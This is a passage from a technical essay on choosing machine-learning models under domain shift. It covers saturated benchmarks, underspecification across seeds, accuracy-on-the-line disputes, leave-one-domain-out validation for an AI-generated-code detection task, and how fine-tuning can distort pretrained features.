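Three models are also too few to separate the effect of validation score from that of size. Earlier sections gave validation scores and labelled-sample test scores for seven other systems, by Khamitov and by Yotkova and colleagues, with validation scores between 0.963 and 0.988. Across these seven, the Spearman rank correlation between validation and test scores is −0.07, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Adding the logistic regression on three simple ratios, which had by far the lowest validation score (0.648) and a higher test score than any of the seven, lowers the correlation to −0.38. With so few systems, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but there is no sign of the positive correlation needed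 to select models by validation score.

### What a ceiling does to the scores

A benchmark is saturated when most good models score close to the maximum. This compresses the differences between scores, so an improvement from 0.991 to 0.996 looks negligible even though it removes more than half of the errors.

Researchers often undo this with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2, so the scale stretches without limit as accuracy approaches 1. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, which is rough but good enough here, the three Qwen models score 2.37, 2.51 and 2.65 on validation, with almost equal gaps between them. On test they score −0.13, 0.71 and 0.80, so the first gap is about nine times the second. Compression therefore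 explains why the validation differences look small, but not why they predict test scores so poorly.

When validation scores are compressed, developers may also choose between models based on noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, changing only the random seed. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set, even though it came from the same source as the validation data. Most of the variation in test scores came from which examples happened to be in the test set. The paper estimates that the runs' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.80 points for their measured test accuracy. For BERT-large, the true differences were about ten times larger, and validation scores predicted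 test scores better.

### Equal scores from different models

Models with the same validation score can learn different things. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other data, arbitrary details of training determine which behaviour the developer gets.

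Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the longer infectious period, and under 5% with the shorter one.

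In the blank-line example from the previous section, the accidental cue was right 99% of the time in training, more often than the genuine signal, so every well-trained model would follow it and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Suppose instead that the genuine signal is also right 99% of the time. A model that follows either one then scores 99% on validation data, and combining the two doesn't help, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. In the new domain, the model that follows the blank line scores 50% and the model that follows the genuine signal scores 99%.

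A developer can distinguish structural failure from underspecification by training the same model several times with different seeds and scoring the runs on data from other domains. All the runs score badly if the failure is structural, but their scores vary widely if the problem is underspecification.

### A hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran this experiment on natural language inference in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, varying only the classification head's starting values and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

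They then tested the runs on HANS, the challenge set that breaks the word-overlap rule. On five of its six main categories the runs behaved fairly alike. The sixth contains hypotheses made only of words from the premise, in a different arrangement, that do not follow from it. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks that category down:

| Premise pattern | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
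|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing gets 50%, so even the best runs were mediocre. The passive row looks like a structural failure, since every seed failed on it. The other rows show underspecification. Depending on the seed, a researcher who ran the experiment once could have concluded that BERT understands who did what to whom in two-thirds of sentences or in none.

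The runs had found separate solutions rather than more or less noisy versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues tested whether two fine-tuned models can be joined by a path through parameter space along which the loss stays low. Grouping the 100 BERTs by this property gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their score on the variable HANS category. A run that ends up among the word-overlap models is therefore unlikely to leave that group with a little more training.

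D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT-large and also varied the pre-training seed. They pre-trained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the development data, and the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07. The correlation was 0.40 and 0.43 on two other stress tests that added spelling errors, but between −0.07 and 0.08 on two that added the meaningless phrase "and true is true". The validation score seems to remain somewhat useful for ranking models when the new data are a noisier version of the old, but not when they target a particular habit of the models.

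These correlations are limited as evidence because much of the ordering of the validation scores was noise, which cannot predict performance on other data. The development set has 9,815 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the scores span only one point. The study shows that validation scores cannot choose between seeds, but not that they cannot choose between models that really differ, as the three Qwen models do.

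The pattern also appears in models that score closer to the maximum than the 84% on MNLI. The same team fine-tuned BERT-large to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and the models scored between 0.960 and 0.965. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about professions, measured as a correlation with American employment statistics, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08). McCoy and colleagues cite a more extreme case from 2018, in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 small networks from scratch on an artificial symbol-replacement task. All scored above 99% on data like their training data, but their scores on one out-of-distribution set ranged from near 0% to over 90%.

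The same pattern appears in newer models. In 2025, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned much larger generative models three times each. The standard deviation of OPT-30B's accuracy across runs was 0.1 points on SNLI, its training dataset, and 3.9 points on MNLI. For the newer OLMo2-32B, it was 0.1 points on SNLI and 5.1 on MNLI. The very small training sets probably increase this variation.

### The dispute over accuracy on the line

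Runs that differ only in their random seed are hard to rank by validation score because they are so alike. Developers more often compare different architectures, sizes or settings, and for a while the evidence that validation scores could rank those models looked very encouraging.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a probit transform of both axes, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for a re-collected version of ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years. It lay well below the diagonal, so every model lost accuracy on the shifted data, but models that did better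 on familiar data nearly always did better on shifted data too. Changing the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the training time moved a model along the line.

They explain the line with a small model. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier has a direction θ of length 1 and labels each point by the side it falls on. The probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. In the new data the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting gives

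probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so it produces a straight line. Only the last term can move a classifier off that line. In that term, θ·Δ is the overlap between the classifier's direction and a random direction. Two unrelated directions hardly overlap in a space with many dimensions, so the term is close to zero. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 99.1% accuracy falls to 95.1% and one with 99.6% falls to 96.8%, so their order stays the same.

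The linear relation depends on Δ being unrelated to θ. Miller and colleagues note that it can become highly non-linear if an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the classifiers. A test set in which a shortcut stops working has much the same effect without an adversary. Fine-tuning has turned θ towards the shortcut and the shift is along the shortcut, so Δ and θ overlap heavily. The classifiers that relied on the shortcut most lose the most accuracy, and they may well have the best validation scores.

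Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their own finding. The clearest was Camelyon17, which tests whether models can find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one, and the spread remained after averaging ten runs of each model.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of one network, each pre-trained with a different seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every copy, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones rose, which is worse for ranking models than scatter. The differences on familiar data were small,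 and the trend sometimes showed only on an enlarged plot. It became obvious when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features, because these covered a much wider range of scores. For several copies, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones and then fell.

They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On two of these, the epoch with the best in-distribution score clearly differed from the one with the best score on shifted data. They also found an inverse pattern in another team's published results on three natural language inference benchmarks, which that team had not pointed out. The same team's question answering experiments, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive pattern.

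Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of how they chose models. If every model in a comparison has trained for the same number of epochs and reached its best in-distribution score, the scores fall in a narrow range where no trend can appear. They criticise a 2023 benchmark paper that reported no correlation between the two scores when all its methods had in-distribution scores of 98–99%. The fine-tuned classifiers on Task 13 have the same problem. The seven systems with a rank correlation of −0.07 all come from such a narrow range, so that figure can't show what happens outside it.

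The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The models in the image study ranged from weak to excellent, and a weak model that improves usually improves everywhere, because it is learning patterns that hold in both the validation data and the unseen domains. Teney and colleagues looked at models that had already learned most of those patterns and were picking up the rest. In the same data, performance on unseen domains can therefore rise with the validation score over the full range of models, yet fall as the score rises among the best ones. Teney and colleagues concede that it is hard to say how common inverse correlations are, and the dataset they examined most closely was one that Miller and colleagues had already listed as an exception. The results from Teney and colleagues show that a higher validation score is not always better, but they don't justify choosing the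 model with the lower score.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features, can also be enough to make the correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on unseen domains negative. Nuisance features are inputs that carry no information about the label. A shortcut makes a negative correlation more likely because it tends to overshadow the more complex genuine signal.

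Most of this evidence comes from images. For more recent language models, the tables in Boglioni and colleagues allow a direct check. They fine-tuned four OPT and three OLMo2 models on SNLI and tested all seven on seven other datasets. Ranking the models by their average SNLI accuracy, and again by their average accuracy on each other dataset, gives these correlations:

| Test dataset | Rank correlation with SNLI accuracy |
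|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.93 |
| RTE | 0.86 |
| SciTail | 0.54 |
| ANLI | 0.31 |
| HANS | 0.29 |
| WNLI | −0.04 |
| PAWS | −0.11 |

With seven models, only the figures for MNLI and RTE are reliably above zero. The SNLI score ranks the models well on MNLI, which other crowd workers wrote to similar instructions, and on RTE, a general entailment dataset. It ranks them poorly on ANLI, HANS and PAWS, which researchers built to defeat simple strategies. On PAWS, every OPT model scores at chance, while all three OLMo2 models score above it, including two with lower SNLI scores than any OPT model. So the relationship between validation score and score on other data can differ between families with different pre-training. Miller and colleagues found the same with wildlife photographs, where the relationship for pre-trained models differed from that for models trained from scratch. A validation score is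 therefore a better guide within one family than across families.

### Re-testing old benchmarks

Researchers can also check a saturated benchmark directly by building a new test set for it years later and rescoring the old models. Two careful re-tests in language processing show how informative a high score can still be.

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a passage from the paragraph. By 2020 the best models on its leaderboard were about as accurate as careful human readers. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) used the original procedure to collect new questions on four sources of text, then tested more than 100 leaderboard models on them. In the table, the second-to-last column gives human scores, and the last column gives the share of the variance in the new scores explained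 by a straight-line fit to the old scores.

| New source | Average change in models' F1 | Average change in people's F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | about −1.5 | – | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* articles | −3.8 | −0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | −14.0 | −2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon product reviews | −17.4 | −3.0 | 0.89 |

The small change in scores on new Wikipedia articles shows that the models had hardly adapted to the old test set's particular questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting, even though teams had compared models on that set for years. Scores fell a lot on Reddit and Amazon, and human scores show that the questions there were not much harder. But the ranking of models mostly held, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.19 points on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon. A developer who picked the leaderboard's best model would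 have had a good model for product reviews too, but would have overestimated its score on them by 17 points.

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) did the same for named-entity recognition. The CoNLL-2003 test set is Reuters news from December 1996. They labelled Reuters articles from the same days of December 2020 in the original style and trained more than 20 models on the old training data. The old benchmark was close to saturated, with a ceiling below 100. When Liu and Ritter relabelled the old test set, they agreed with its official labels at an F1 of 95.5, and the best published model had reached 94.6.

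Some models with near-ceiling scores did no worse on newer text. RoBERTa-large scored 92.7 on the 1996 news and 93.3 on the 2020 news. LUKE, the best model in the comparison, went from 94.3 to 95.3. Both were trained on labels more than 20 years older than the 2020 text.

Other models with similar scores on the old test did much worse on the new one. Flair, an older network that reads text character by character, scored 0.25 points below RoBERTa-large on the old test (92.5) but 6 points below it on the new one (87.3). Fourteen of the 21 main models scored within 1.7 points of each other on the old test, from 91.0 to 92.7, but their scores on the new test ranged from 72.6 to 93.3. The rank correlation between old and new scores is 0.78 for all 21 models and 0.57 for those fourteen.

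Liu and Ritter drew a new random split from the old data and found that nearly all models did as well on it or better, so adaptive overfitting does not explain the drops. They attribute the drops mostly to the age of the pre-training text. When they re-trained the pre-trained part of one older model, ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019, its score on the old data fell from 92.4 to 92.1, while its score on the new data rose from 87.1 to 90.8. Choosing between the two versions by their scores on the old data would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the new data.

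Liu and Ritter conclude that the old test understated progress, because each point gained on it corresponded to a gain of 2.7 points on modern news. This also makes the old test less useful for choosing a model today, because large differences between models on modern news show up as small ones on the old test.

### When saturation misleads

A high score on a saturated benchmark misled in some of these cases and not in others. The table sets them side by side.

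| Training data and new data | Known cheap cue in training | Does the new data break it? | What the old score still tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, then four new sources | None established | – | The ranking, but not the level |
| CoNLL-2003, then 2020 news | None established | – | A rough ranking, weak among close scores |
| MNLI, then MNLI's unseen genres | Word overlap, workers' habits | No | The level, to within about a point |
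| MNLI, then HANS | Word overlap | Yes | Almost nothing about which run is better |
| Task 13 training data, then its test set | Character sequences, formatting | Yes | Nothing visible among scores of 0.96 to 0.99 |

The two MNLI rows are the most useful pair because the training data are identical. D'Amour and colleagues' models scored between 83.8% and 84.7% on genres missing from the training data, slightly higher than on familiar genres. So an unseen domain doesn't lower accuracy by itself, as long as the cues from the training data still predict the label there. On HANS, where word overlap no longer predicts the label, the same kind of model scored close to zero on some sentences.

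A saturated score is therefore misleading only if a superficial cue is strong enough to take a model close to the ceiling and then fails on the new data. It also matters that all the training data come from one source, or from sources that share the cue. If half of Task 13's training data had been research code in which character patterns indicated the opposite label, a model relying on them would have scored badly on validation data and the developer would have noticed. Near the ceiling, this reliance is harder to detect because models that depend on the cue score almost the same as models that do not.

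Most of this can be checked before any new data arrive. The developer can count the sources in the training data, train a shallow classifier and compare its score with the fine-tuned model's, and compare the differences between models with their standard errors. On Task 13, the first two checks come out badly, because the training data come from a single domain and a linear model on character sequences reaches 0.970. The third comes out better, since the differences between models are real, though tiny. Only checking whether the cue stops predicting the label on new data requires examples from another source.

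Rejecting any model whose validation score is clearly below the others is a sensible way to catch a run that failed to train, but it would have been a poor way to choose between methods on Task 13. A cut-off of 0.9 would have kept the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which went on to score 0.450, and rejected the logistic regression on three ratios, which scored 0.639.

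## Building a validation set that predicts unseen domains

A random split of the training data can't show whether a cue will stop working elsewhere. But most datasets combine several sources, so a developer can set one source aside, train on the rest and measure what happens. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the domains in the data and count the examples of each class in each domain.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, or keep all versions of an example on the same side of every split.
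3. Split the data by domain instead of at random.
4. Train one model per domain, leaving that domain out each time.
5. Choose settings and checkpoints by the scores on the left-out domains.
6. Report the score on every left-out domain, including the worst.

These scores predict performance on unseen domains only if those domains differ from the training domains in roughly the way the training domains differ from each other.

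### Listing the domains and removing duplicates

A domain can be defined by any recorded property of the data that might change when the model is used. In the Task 13 training data, the programming language and the generator vary but the kind of code does not, so no split of this data can test how well a model generalizes to research code.

Counting the classes can also show that a split by domain is impossible. In the blood-test example, all the healthy samples came from university students, so leaving the students out would have left no healthy samples for training.

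If the training data contain copies of validation examples, the validation score partly measures memorisation. If a share d of the validation examples have copies in the training data and the model has memorised them all, its measured accuracy is d + (1 − d)a, where a is its accuracy on the other examples. With a = 0.80 and d = 0.2, the measured accuracy is 0.84. Hashing the text after normalising whitespace finds exact copies. To find near-duplicates, a developer can divide the number of five-token sequences that two examples share by the number that occur in either.

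Rewritten versions of an example are harder to find this way, so it helps to know how the data were made. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained models on maths questions, some of which were variants of the same original question, and put all variants of a question on the same side of the split. One of their validation sets had 305 examples but only 244 original questions, so it held less independent information than 305 unrelated questions would.

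Copies of the same example can also appear in different domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) uses a dataset of handwritten digits in which each domain is a different angle of rotation. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain, so a model tested on a new angle has already trained on those digits. The paper avoids this by giving each domain its own digits. A code dataset could have the same problem if it contains C++ and Java solutions to the same contest problem. When Java is the left-out language, the developer should also remove the C++ solutions to every problem that appears in the Java data.

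Skurla and colleagues removed duplicates from their Task 13 training data. The official test set was unlabelled, so they also tested on DroidCollection's test set to get results for each language. They first deleted every snippet that was also in their training or validation data, which left about 50,000 snippets of each class.

### Leaving one language out

In each fold (one round of training and testing), Ispas and Nisioi, whose CodeBERT came sixth, trained on two of the three training languages and made predictions for the third, leaving out each language once. Without balancing, the training data for the fold that leaves out Java would have been 95% Python. They therefore sampled equal numbers of examples per language and per label, repeating examples where a language had too few. The table shows the three folds. The last column assumes that every language reached the maximum.

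| Left-out language | Training languages | Maximum examples per language | Average uses of each original example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | C++ and Java | 40,000 | C++ 1.7, Java 2.1 |
| C++ | Python and Java | 80,000 | Java 4.1 |
| Java | Python and C++ | 80,000 | C++ 3.4 |

The repeats stay within the training data, so they don't leak into the left-out language. But using a Java solution four times adds no new information about Java, and it makes the solution easier to memorise.

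Validating on a programming language left out of training penalises some shortcuts that a random split rewards. For example, machine-written code is shorter than human-written code in C++ and Java but longer in Python. A model that learns from C++ and Java to flag short code as machine-written will do badly on left-out Python. A model that learned a separate length rule for each language would do well on a random split.

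Averaging the fold scores is better than pooling the predictions, which would give Python far too much weight. If each fold predicts every snippet in its left-out language, 91.5% of the pooled predictions are for Python, and all of those come from the model trained on C++ and Java. Ispas and Nisioi chose one of their thresholds on the combined left-out predictions, so that threshold may mostly reflect Python.

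Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a version in which the developer picks the settings with the best average score on the left-out domains and then retrains on all the domains. The chosen checkpoint comes from a model trained without one domain, so the developer can't reuse it, but can train for the same number of steps.

### What three languages and one kind of code cannot simulate

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that leaving domains out assumes the training and test domains are all drawn from a common distribution over domains. Three languages are three draws from that distribution. If scores on new languages had a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over three of them would have a standard error of 0.09, too large to separate most of the detectors in this competition.

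The three languages are also an uneven sample. C++ and Java both mark blocks with braces and declare types, so training on one helps a good deal with the other. Only the Python fold tests a big change in syntax. The five new test languages all use braces, so a final model trained on C++, Java and Python may be better prepared for them than the Python fold suggests.

Leaving languages out tests a detector on new languages but not on new kinds of code, which are the larger problem. In *AICD Bench*, a new domain hurt the average detector about twice as much as a new language. The left-out snippets are still contest solutions, so a detector that relies on a cue that works for contest code in all three languages scores well in every fold. Validation would miss the blank-line shortcut from the earlier example if the same two scripts had collected the files in every language, just as the crowd workers'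 habits carried over to MNLI's unseen genres.

A developer can also leave families of generators out of the Task 13 data. A fold that lacks both Java and all code from one family is closer to the test than a fold that lacks only Java. However, three languages and ten families would require 30 training runs for each setting, and all of them would still use the same kind of code.

It is also unclear how much the scheme helped, because Ispas and Nisioi ran no ablations to separate its effect from that of their other changes, such as randomly deleting comments during training.

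### The selection rule as part of the method

Every rule for choosing settings relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much the choice of rule matters. They trained 58,000 image classifiers with fourteen methods on seven multi-domain benchmarks, held out one domain at a time for testing, and used each of three rules to pick the best of 20 random settings. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains for three methods. Plain training minimises the average error over all training examples. IRM is designed to learn a representation on which the same classifier is best in every training domain, and CORAL trains the domains' representations to have similar means and covariances.

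| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data pooled from the training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Validation data from the test domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

Suppose a paper tuned IRM on data from the test domain and compared it with plain training tuned on pooled validation data. It would report a gain of 0.3 points for IRM, even though IRM is 1.2 to 1.8 points worse under every rule. The rule alone moves plain training by 5.5 points, which is more than any of the fourteen methods gains over it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They also want researchers to label results that used the test domain, which they call oracle results. (They summarise their findings as no method beating plain training by more than a point.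 CORAL's lead in the second row is 1.8, but they found no improvement statistically significant.)

In the second row, leaving domains out led to worse settings than ordinary validation did. Almost two-thirds of the 3.4-point difference for plain training comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. That dataset has three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, each fold trains on a single domain. On the other six datasets, the average difference is 1.5 points. These results are for image classifiers from around 2020, and in later experiments with linear classifiers on frozen features, leaving domains out worked better. On Task 13, ordinary validation scores between 0.96 and 0.99 had no visible relation to test scores, so a developer risks little by trying scores from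 left-out domains instead.

Teams with published Task 13 scores selected their models in different ways. Khamitov kept the CodeBERT checkpoint with the best ordinary validation score, Ispas and Nisioi set their threshold partly on left-out languages, and Skurla and colleagues chose checkpoints partly on labelled test snippets. Some of the difference between their scores may therefore come from the selection method.

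Test information can also leak before the official selection begins. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers may have used test results to decide which range of settings to search. It also criticises the common practice of choosing different settings for each test domain, because a deployed model has to handle many domains with the same settings. A developer who holds out three languages should therefore choose one learning rate for all three.

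Choosing a checkpoint can also help less than expected. Chang and colleagues used about 300 validation examples to pick a checkpoint from each of 60 fine-tuning runs on maths questions. On separate test questions, picking by the accuracy of generated answers beat picking by the lowest validation loss by 0.71 points, but beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). Their test questions were much closer to the validation data than Task 13's test is, so the last checkpoint may be a worse choice under a large shift. It is still a useful baseline, because a selection rule that can't beat it on left-out domains isn't worth using.

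### Success on one unseen dataset and failure on another

A single left-out domain would be enough if scores on one unseen dataset predicted scores on all the others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with eight natural language inference datasets: SNLI, MNLI, WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on either SNLI or MNLI, using at most 128 examples, and scored them on all eight datasets at several points during training.

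Simply correlating the scores on two unseen datasets would be misleading. A model that is learning the task improves almost everywhere at once, so the two sets of scores rise together even if they have nothing else in common. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. For each unseen dataset d, they fitted a smooth curve f that predicts the model's accuracy on d from its accuracy on the training dataset. At each checkpoint t, they then calculated how far the model was above or below the curve:

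e(d, t) = accuracy on d at t − f(accuracy on the training dataset at t)

The partial correlation between two unseen datasets is the ordinary correlation between their values of e across checkpoints. Suppose the curves predict 70% on HANS and 60% on PAWS at some checkpoint, and the model gets 75% and 55%. The values of e are then +5 and −5 points. If the signs stay opposite at other checkpoints, the partial correlation is negative, and a checkpoint that does better than predicted on HANS tends to do worse than predicted on PAWS.

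They found no consistent pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither the size of the model nor the choice of training dataset explained the difference. The raw scores show why this matters for a validation set. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the largest model of each family, after fine-tuning on SNLI:

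| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

A developer who had only SciTail as a left-out dataset would choose OPT-30B by 16 points. With only PAWS, they would choose OLMo2-32B by 20 points. MNLI would barely distinguish the two models, because the 1.9-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

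This result may not apply broadly, because all the datasets belong to one task and several are challenge sets, so they differ from each other more than natural domains usually do. The training sets were also tiny, and OPT's scores on unseen data varied widely during training. Even so, the study is good evidence that a single left-out domain is a weak basis for choosing a model, and that an average over several can hide a complete failure on one of them.

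### A harder domain or a failure to transfer

A low score on a left-out domain can mean that the model relied on cues that don't transfer, or that the domain is hard for any model. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures to separate these explanations. The source drop is the model's score on its own training domain minus its score on the new domain. The target drop is the score of a model trained and tested on the new domain minus the original model's score on that domain.

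In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C.

| Shift | Score on A | Score on the new domain | Score after training on the new domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The source drop is 15 points in both rows. For B, 10 of those points arise because B is harder than A, and only 5 are a failure to transfer. For C, there is no failure to transfer, because the model trained on A scores higher on C than a model trained on C. In general, the source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty between the two domains. The source drop can also hide a failure to transfer when the new domain is easier. A model trained on C might score 70 there and 85 on A, and so seem robust,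 although a model trained on A would score 90.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks. In natural language inference, where the domains were five MNLI genres, differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variance in the fine-tuned models' source drops. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where models identify the opinion on each feature of a product or service, differences in difficulty explained only 27%. The drops were also much larger in this task, averaging 24 points for RoBERTa-large, so most of that loss was a real failure to transfer.

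Their results also show why it is useful to report the worst domain separately. In ordinary sentiment analysis, RoBERTa-large lost only 3 points on average when moved to a new domain, but 14 on the worst shift. Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers who rely on source drops and challenge sets exaggerate how fragile models are. The models they fine-tuned are now several years old, and the 2026 Task 13 results show that large drops still happen with newer ones.

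A developer who leaves languages out can estimate the target drop by also training a model on the left-out language alone. On Task 13, difficulty is unlikely to explain a low score on left-out Java, because Qwen3-32B got only 1.76% of the Java validation snippets wrong after training on all three languages. But that reference score, like any score from a random split, may depend partly on accidental cues in the data. If so, no model trained on other languages could match it, and the target drop would overstate how much real skill failed to transfer.

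### Overfitting a small labelled sample from the target

Sometimes a developer has a few labelled examples from the domain where the model will be used. These are the most relevant data available, but they become a less reliable test each time the developer uses them to make a choice. This is probably why Khamitov's combination of syntax-tree features and embeddings sometimes did better on the 1,000 labelled test snippets but worse on the full test.

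This can happen even when no feature is bad. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of about 0.6, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.016. If a developer compares 20 equally good settings with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.03 better than it is. In practice, errors on the same snippets are correlated, which shrinks the effect.

Chang and colleagues measured the effect in 75 fine-tuning runs. They split each set of test questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for picking, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from scoring the checkpoints on the same questions used to select them.

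Mixing the target sample with familiar data can also hide a model's failures on the target sample. Skurla and colleagues combined the 1,000 labelled test snippets with the official validation set, kept at most 1,000 snippets for each pairing of language and generator, and then drew 1,000 of each class. Python, C++ and Java would each supply about 1,000 human-written snippets before that last draw, so if the draw was random, test snippets made up at most a fifth of the human half. Their share of the machine half must have been far smaller, because many generators contributed to it. A checkpoint's score on this mixture therefore depends on whether it wrongly flags a couple of hundred unfamiliar human-written snippets, and hardly at all on whether it catches unfamiliar machine-written ones. Scoring the two sources separately would avoid this.

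The simplest protection is to make choices on one half of the sample and report results on the other. Limiting the number of choices also helps. For their oracle results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each of the 20 settings on the test-domain data only once, at the last checkpoint. They also tried using a smaller set of test-domain data instead of limiting the number of evaluations, but gave up because the results varied too much.

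## Choosing how to fine-tune

A good validation set helps a developer choose among trained models, but all of them may be poor. On the full test for Task 13, the organisers' CodeBERT scored 0.305, and the CodeBERT that Ispas and Nisioi fine-tuned scored 0.737. This gap of 0.43 is larger than the 0.34 gap between Berdichevsky and colleagues' 8-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, so the training procedure can matter as much as the model.

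### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Pre-training on varied data often gives a model features that would work in a new domain as well as in the training domain. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how fine-tuning can spoil them:

1. The developer attaches a new classification head with random weights, so the first predictions are bad and the loss is high.
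2. Training changes the head and the encoder at the same time. The large early errors pass back through the random head into the encoder, which adapts to a head that is still wrong.
3. The features change for inputs like the training examples and change less for very different inputs.
4. The head settles on values that fit the changed features. In a new domain it receives features closer to the original ones and gives wrong answers.

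The third step follows from the form of the gradient. Take a linear model that predicts vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the head. If the rows of X are the training inputs and e is the vector of errors on them, the gradient for B is proportional to v·eᵀ·X. Let u be a direction that the training inputs do not cover, so that Xu = 0. Then the gradient times u is also zero, so training never changes the features Bu.

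Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained encoder already computes this sum, with weights b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is the single number v = 1. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

If the developer trains only the head, v reaches 1 and the model is right on every input. If the developer instead trains all the parameters, starting from v = 2, training lowers both v and b₁ until v·b₁ = 1 but leaves b₂ unchanged. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 3, so training ends at v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but given x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 1.82 instead of 1.

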